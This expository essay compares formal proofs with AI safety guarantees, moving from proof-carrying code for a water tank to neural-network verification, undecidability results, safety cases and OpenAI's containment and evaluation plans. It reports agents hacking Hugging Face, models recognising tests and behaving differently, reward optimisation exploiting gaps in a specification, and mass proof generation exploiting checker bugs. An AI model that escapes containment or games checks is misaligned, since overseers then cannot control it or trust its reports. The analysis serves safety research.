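Computer scientists have long sorted the requirements on a program into safety properties and liveness properties, and Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made the distinction precise in *Defining Liveness* (1985). A safety property requires that nothing bad happens, for example that a water tank never overflows. Formally, every run that violates it has a finite initial part after which no continuation can satisfy it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the tank is full some day, so every finite initial part of a run has some continuation that satisfies it. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of runs is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

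A safety property is a Π⁰₁ sentence only if a computation can confirm each violation. Suppose a program prints numbers and must never print the number of a program that runs forever. This is a safety property, because the program cannot take back a wrong number. But no computation can confirm in every case that a printed number is wrong, since that would mean waiting forever. The requirement is that for every printed number there is a step at which the corresponding program stops, which is a Π⁰₂ sentence.

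Much of what people fear from AI is even further from Π⁰₁ form. A computation can recognize that a program has written outside its own memory, but nobody knows how to write a computation that recognizes harmful medical advice.

A deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The tank will be full within 24 hours" fails at a definite moment if the tank is not full when the 24 hours are up. Someone has to find a suitable deadline, as with Euclid's bound on the next prime, but many practical goals come with one.

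A guarantee can also rely on a Π⁰₁ sentence that has not been proved. In *Why Theorems*, an online discussion of what theorems can do for AI safety, one participant would be comfortable turning on an AI that is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. The guarantee would be relative to the conjecture, which computers have confirmed for every even number from 4 to 4 × 10¹⁸. The same participant thinks finding the right theorem is probably harder than proving it. In the example, the hard part is establishing that the AI's safety is equivalent to the conjecture.

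### A program that comes with a proof

In 1997 George Necula described proof-carrying code. A supplier sends a program with a proof that it obeys the recipient's rules, and the recipient checks the proof instead of trusting the supplier. The supplier could be an AI system.

Suppose a water company has a tank that holds 100 units. The pump adds 8 units an hour when it runs, and customers draw between 0 and 5 units an hour. The company asks an untrusted AI system for a program that never lets the level exceed 100. The system returns the rule "run the pump for the next hour if the gauge reads 90 or less", with a proof:

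1. At the start, the level is at most 100.
2. If the level is at most 90 and the pump runs, the level stays at or below 98 for the next hour.
3. If the level is above 90, the pump is off, so the level does not rise.
4. So if the level is at most 100 at the start of an hour, it is at most 100 at the end. By induction, it never exceeds 100.

A proof checker can verify a formal version of these lines, and it makes no difference how the AI system found them or how unreliable its other outputs are. The conclusion covers every pattern of demand for an unlimited time, which no amount of testing could do. It rests on five things:

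- The checker accepts only correct proofs, and its logic is consistent.
- The formal specification expresses what the company wants.
- The description of the pump, the tank and the customers is accurate.
- The computer runs the program that the proof is about.
- The company uses nothing else that the AI system has supplied without checking it too.

The proof treats the gauge reading as the level. Suppose instead that the gauge can read up to e units too low. The pump may then run when the level is 90 + e and raise it to 98 + e, so the tank is safe if e is at most 2. If e is 3, some pattern of demand can bring the level to 93 while the gauge reads 90, and an hour without customers then takes it to 101. Given the rest of the description, the guarantee is equivalent to the assumption that the gauge never reads more than 2 units low.

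This is a small reversal, and the company can use it to decide which instrument to spend money on. *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, an online critique of theoretical work on AI agents, recommends a similar first step, which is to link each theory to explicit axioms so that others can judge how defensible it is. Reversals would also show which of those axioms the theory needs.

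The specification needs as much care. The rule "never run the pump" also keeps the level below 100, and its proof is shorter. The company could exclude that rule by requiring that an empty tank reach 50 units within 17 hours. The first rule meets this requirement because the level rises by at least 3 units every hour the pump runs.

The transfer result here is that if the checker accepts a proof about a program, the program meets the specification. The developers of verified proof checkers found that the checker's own logic cannot prove this for all proofs, so premise 4 requires a base somewhat stronger than that logic. Like Burgess's finitist, the company can do without the general statement only for proofs short enough to read.

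The company is better off than the finitist in another respect. Translating a WKL₀ proof into PRA can lengthen it beyond any practical limit, whereas the AI system supplies a proof that the checker can use as it stands. Mathematicians already work this way informally. Patey could use the lemma from Claude Opus 5.5 without having to judge the model's reliability, because he was able to check and rewrite its proof.

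### Trusting a description of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proposed extending this approach to what AI systems do in the world. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If the world model is probabilistic, the proof can bound the probability of harm. They grade the options for each part by how much assurance each provides, so they do not expect every application to have a complete proof. The guarantee is relative to the world model, as the water company's is relative to its description of the tank.

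*Provably Safe Systems* (2023), an earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, made stronger claims for proofs of this kind. In reply, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* notes that people already use DNA synthesis machines without a guarantee that nobody can make smallpox with them, and drones without a proof that they cannot crash. The author concludes that scepticism should be the default.

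The smallpox example combines a claim about software with a claim about biology. The first is that a machine's software never synthesizes a sequence on a given list, which is a Π⁰₁ sentence that current methods could prove. The second is that the list contains every dangerous sequence, which no proof checker can settle. The same distinction applies to drones. In a program run by DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, engineers built aircraft software with proofs about its security, though these proofs do not rule out a crash in a storm. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that professional attackers could not take over the flight controls even when they started with control of another computer on board.

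Even a base consisting only of computers is less secure than PRA. In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone, Heiser and colleagues proved that about 8,700 lines of C code, the core of an operating system, meet their specification, assuming that the compiler and hardware work correctly. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that read protected memory by exploiting the way processors execute instructions ahead of time. A proof that describes processors without this behaviour is still valid, but it doesn't protect against the attacks. Simpson's base does not share this weakness, because no discovery about processors could make 2 + 3 = 3 + 2 false.

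Premise 2 therefore holds well for logic, fairly well for software, and only in some cases for the physical world. Guarantees about software may be enough for some important purposes, because containing an AI system is largely a matter of computer security. One participant in a discussion under *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible* grants that some formal proofs are impossible, but expects that many, or even all, of the security properties people want from software could be proved.

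### Proofs about neural networks

Checking a proof works when the AI system's output is a program or a theorem, but a chatbot's answer to a question usually has no specification to prove it against. A guarantee about such answers would have to be about the neural network that produces them, and the evidence for guarantees of that kind comes from very small networks.

Katz, Barrett, Dill and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified 300-unit networks from an experimental system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. They checked, for example, that a network does not raise an alarm over a distant and much slower aircraft. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete for networks of this common type, so the time to solve the worst cases probably grows exponentially with network size. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard later showed, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating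 Point Numerical Error* (2020), that some networks misclassify inputs for which a verifier had certified them, because the verifier models the network with exact real numbers while the computer running it rounds them.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network makes it easier to prove something about it. They trained small transformers, the same basic design as today's language models, to output the largest number in a short list. The simplest way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible list. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 lists, which is manageable, but with ten there are more than 10¹⁸.

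A shorter proof has to use some account of how the network finds the largest number. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and a more faithful account of it gave a tighter bound on accuracy. The main obstacle was the small errors that no account explained. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing the answer the wrong way at once, which can make the bound useless even if they mostly cancel out in practice.

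In a follow-up later that year, Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross extended the approach to a part of the transformer that the first study had left out, using networks that add numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number. Both tasks have an obvious specification, and the networks are tiny. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 fragments. Nobody has a short proof of anything comparably important about such a model, so premise 3 has yet to be shown for whole networks.

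### What undecidability rules out

Some writers argue that only partial guarantees are possible, or that even these achieve little. They rely mainly on Rice's theorem of 1953, which concerns properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others do not, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has the property. The proof is short when the property is a kind of safety. For any program p, we can write a program q that first runs p in isolation and then, if p stops, does something forbidden. Then q is safe if and only if p never stops. An algorithm that could decide whether any given program is safe could therefore also decide whether any given program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

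Rice's theorem rules out methods that give the right answer about every program. The transfer result only needs a method that never approves an unsafe program, like the water company's checker, even if it fails to approve many safe ones. Every such method fails to approve some safe programs, just as every consistent theory to which Gödel's theorem applies leaves some true Π⁰₁ sentences unproved.

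*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that no agent can have an internal procedure that is both sound and complete for judging which agents, itself included, are generally intelligent. The proof does not rule out a procedure that is sound but incomplete, which would never certify an agent wrongly.

*Machines that Halt Resolve the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2025), by Gabriel de Melo and colleagues, uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. It also describes an infinite class of models built from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, and recommends designing AI systems within such a class and requiring every run to end after finitely many steps. The paper first appeared as a preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). *The Verification Gap*, a forum post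 warning that universal verification is impossible, cites de Melo and colleagues for the undecidability result.

The positive half depends on finding a property that survives when operations are combined. Opening either of two valves alone may be harmless even if opening both floods the basement. The property "if the water level starts at or below 100, it stays there" does survive, because each operation starts from the safe level the previous one left. Requiring that runs end helps less. A language model already produces each word fragment in a fixed number of steps, so one could in principle verify it by trying every input, but there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ of them.

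Aran Nayebi restricted the length of a run instead, in one of the two papers that *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* presents. An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Nayebi proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary agent that an attacker has modified will ever stop being corrigible. But an efficient randomized procedure can certify that such an agent stays corrigible for a fixed number of steps. This guarantee is bounded, like a proof that a theory has no contradiction shorter than a given length. People can renew it when it runs out if they still control the agent.

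The other constraint that theorists emphasize is self-modification. According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), no algorithm can certify in advance, for every system, that a safety property will survive the system's next change to itself. The paper concludes that lasting certification is possible only for "narrow" systems, whose behaviour has stopped changing.

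This goes further than the theorem allows. Suppose the water company installs a fixed gatekeeper that accepts a new control program only after checking a proof that the program keeps the level at or below 100. The control programs can then change indefinitely, and the tank will not overflow if the gatekeeper's logic is consistent and the description of the tank is accurate. The gatekeeper itself cannot change so freely, because approving a successor that relies on the same logic runs into the Löbian obstacle.

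The preprint describes practical methods such as proof-carrying code more accurately. These methods leave the tension between safety and generality in place and "choose where, along it, to stand". Simpson makes the same kind of choice when he prefers WKL₀ to all of Z₂.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) instead challenges the assumption that someone can write the specification. Developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task, and according to the paper this is also why they cannot make the result safe. The argument does not account for the fact that judging a result can be much easier than producing it. Nobody has a complete list of rules for discovering proofs, yet a few hundred lines of code can check one. The argument is much stronger for tasks where judging is nearly as hard as doing, such as giving fair advice about a political decision, and these make up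 a large part of what people ask of AI systems.

### Safety cases

For goals without a formal specification, developers have turned to the safety case, which comes from older safety-critical industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues for asking developers of the most capable systems to provide such arguments. In sketches published in 2024, the AI developer Anthropic considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible" and aimed instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally with a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

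Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort arguments that an AI system is safe into four categories. A developer can argue that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it from causing one, that it is trustworthy although it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. The last is closest to self-certification, because developers would need some independent reason to believe the advisers.

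In September 2026 OpenAI applied the idea to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends requiring structured safety documentation before any such training of its most advanced models continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity. The guidelines cover the model's training, its containment and the monitoring of its actions. They do not apply to deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

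卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* gives the procedure in more detail. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Any senior leader reviewing the case can veto the run. OpenAI is also to have a plan ready for pausing all affected runs if a newly discovered problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

A theorem doesn't need such a plan, because no later discovery can weaken a proven result, such as that WKL₀ is conservative over PRA. A safety case rests on evidence, so its conclusion can turn out to be false even if the evidence was accurate and the reasoning was good. It therefore fits premise 3 poorly. It does resemble the third item on the water company's list, the description of the tank, which the company would also have to revise if it found a leak in the gauge.

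By 18 November 2026, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases as a working process. The company wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during training it relied heavily on security, cutting the computers off from the internet and monitoring the models. It had also learned not to rely on isolation alone, after its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July.

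Two days earlier OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, is to assess four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

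The third claim concerns a finite record, so a computation that could recognize an attempt could settle it. The fourth, like a Π⁰₁ sentence, is a universal claim, covering everything a model might do, but nobody has a formal definition of detectable reasoning that would turn it into such a sentence. The blog post also criticizes the terms of access, which fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. An assessor with partial access is like a proof checker that receives only some lines of a proof.

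OpenAI then proposed something closer to a bounded guarantee. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before its model passes a limit. OpenAI suggests defining the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts what comes next in a text.

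The bound in a bounded consistency proof is exact because anyone can count the symbols, but the proposed limits are not exact. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become considerably more capable without approaching the limit.

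### Behaviour outside the guarantee

The comparison with Simpson is weakest on premise 5. A finitist only loses a tool when a theorem is not finitarily reducible, but an AI system's behaviour still occurs when it falls outside a guarantee. Simpson could present 85 percent of mathematics as a great success, but if a guarantee covers 85 percent of the million actions a system takes each day, 150,000 actions a day are not covered.

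One reply is to let the system act only when it has a certificate, and otherwise have it do something harmless. The program that ran the pump only after finding a proof worked this way, and so does the gatekeeper. The system then doesn't act outside the guarantee, much as a finitist doesn't use a theorem that hasn't been reduced to finitist methods.

The reply has limits. Inaction can be harmful, since leaving the pump off is dangerous if the tank supplies fire hydrants. A check on actions cannot easily cover words, because an answer can persuade someone to do harm that the check does not detect. A system that must wait for certificates also does less than its competitors. InfoCom reports that OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models despite the harm to its competitive position, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI wants common standards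 partly so that more careful developers are not at a disadvantage.

The other difficulty is that an AI system that has learned to maximize a reward may end up exploiting whatever its guarantee omits, even without anything like malice, whereas a formal system like WKL₀ does no such optimizing. If the water company rewards its AI system for keeping the tank as full as possible, the best simple rule is to run the pump at any reading up to 92, since 92 + 8 = 100. The proof is as good as before, and the checker accepts it. But the old rule was safe with a gauge that read up to 2 units low. Nobody wrote that margin into the specification, so the optimization used it up, and the new rule fails if the gauge reads low by any amount.

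A system that generates millions of candidate proofs and keeps whichever one the checker accepts is also far more likely than an honest author to exploit an unknown bug in the checker. A second, independently written checker would help, because a false proof would then have to exploit a bug in each.

Despite these worries, a proof has an advantage over a test. A true Π⁰₁ sentence holds in every case, so a system cannot find an exception however hard it searches. But a system can learn to recognize a test and behave differently during it, and 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for tracking this. With a proof, a system can exploit only the assumptions, which people can list and try to break first. In the tank example, they would add the gauge's error to the description, and the checker would then reject the rule with 92.

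OpenAI tests containment in a similar way, by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from. These attempts are useful evidence if the attacking models are at least as capable as the models they stand in for and do not hide any way out they find.
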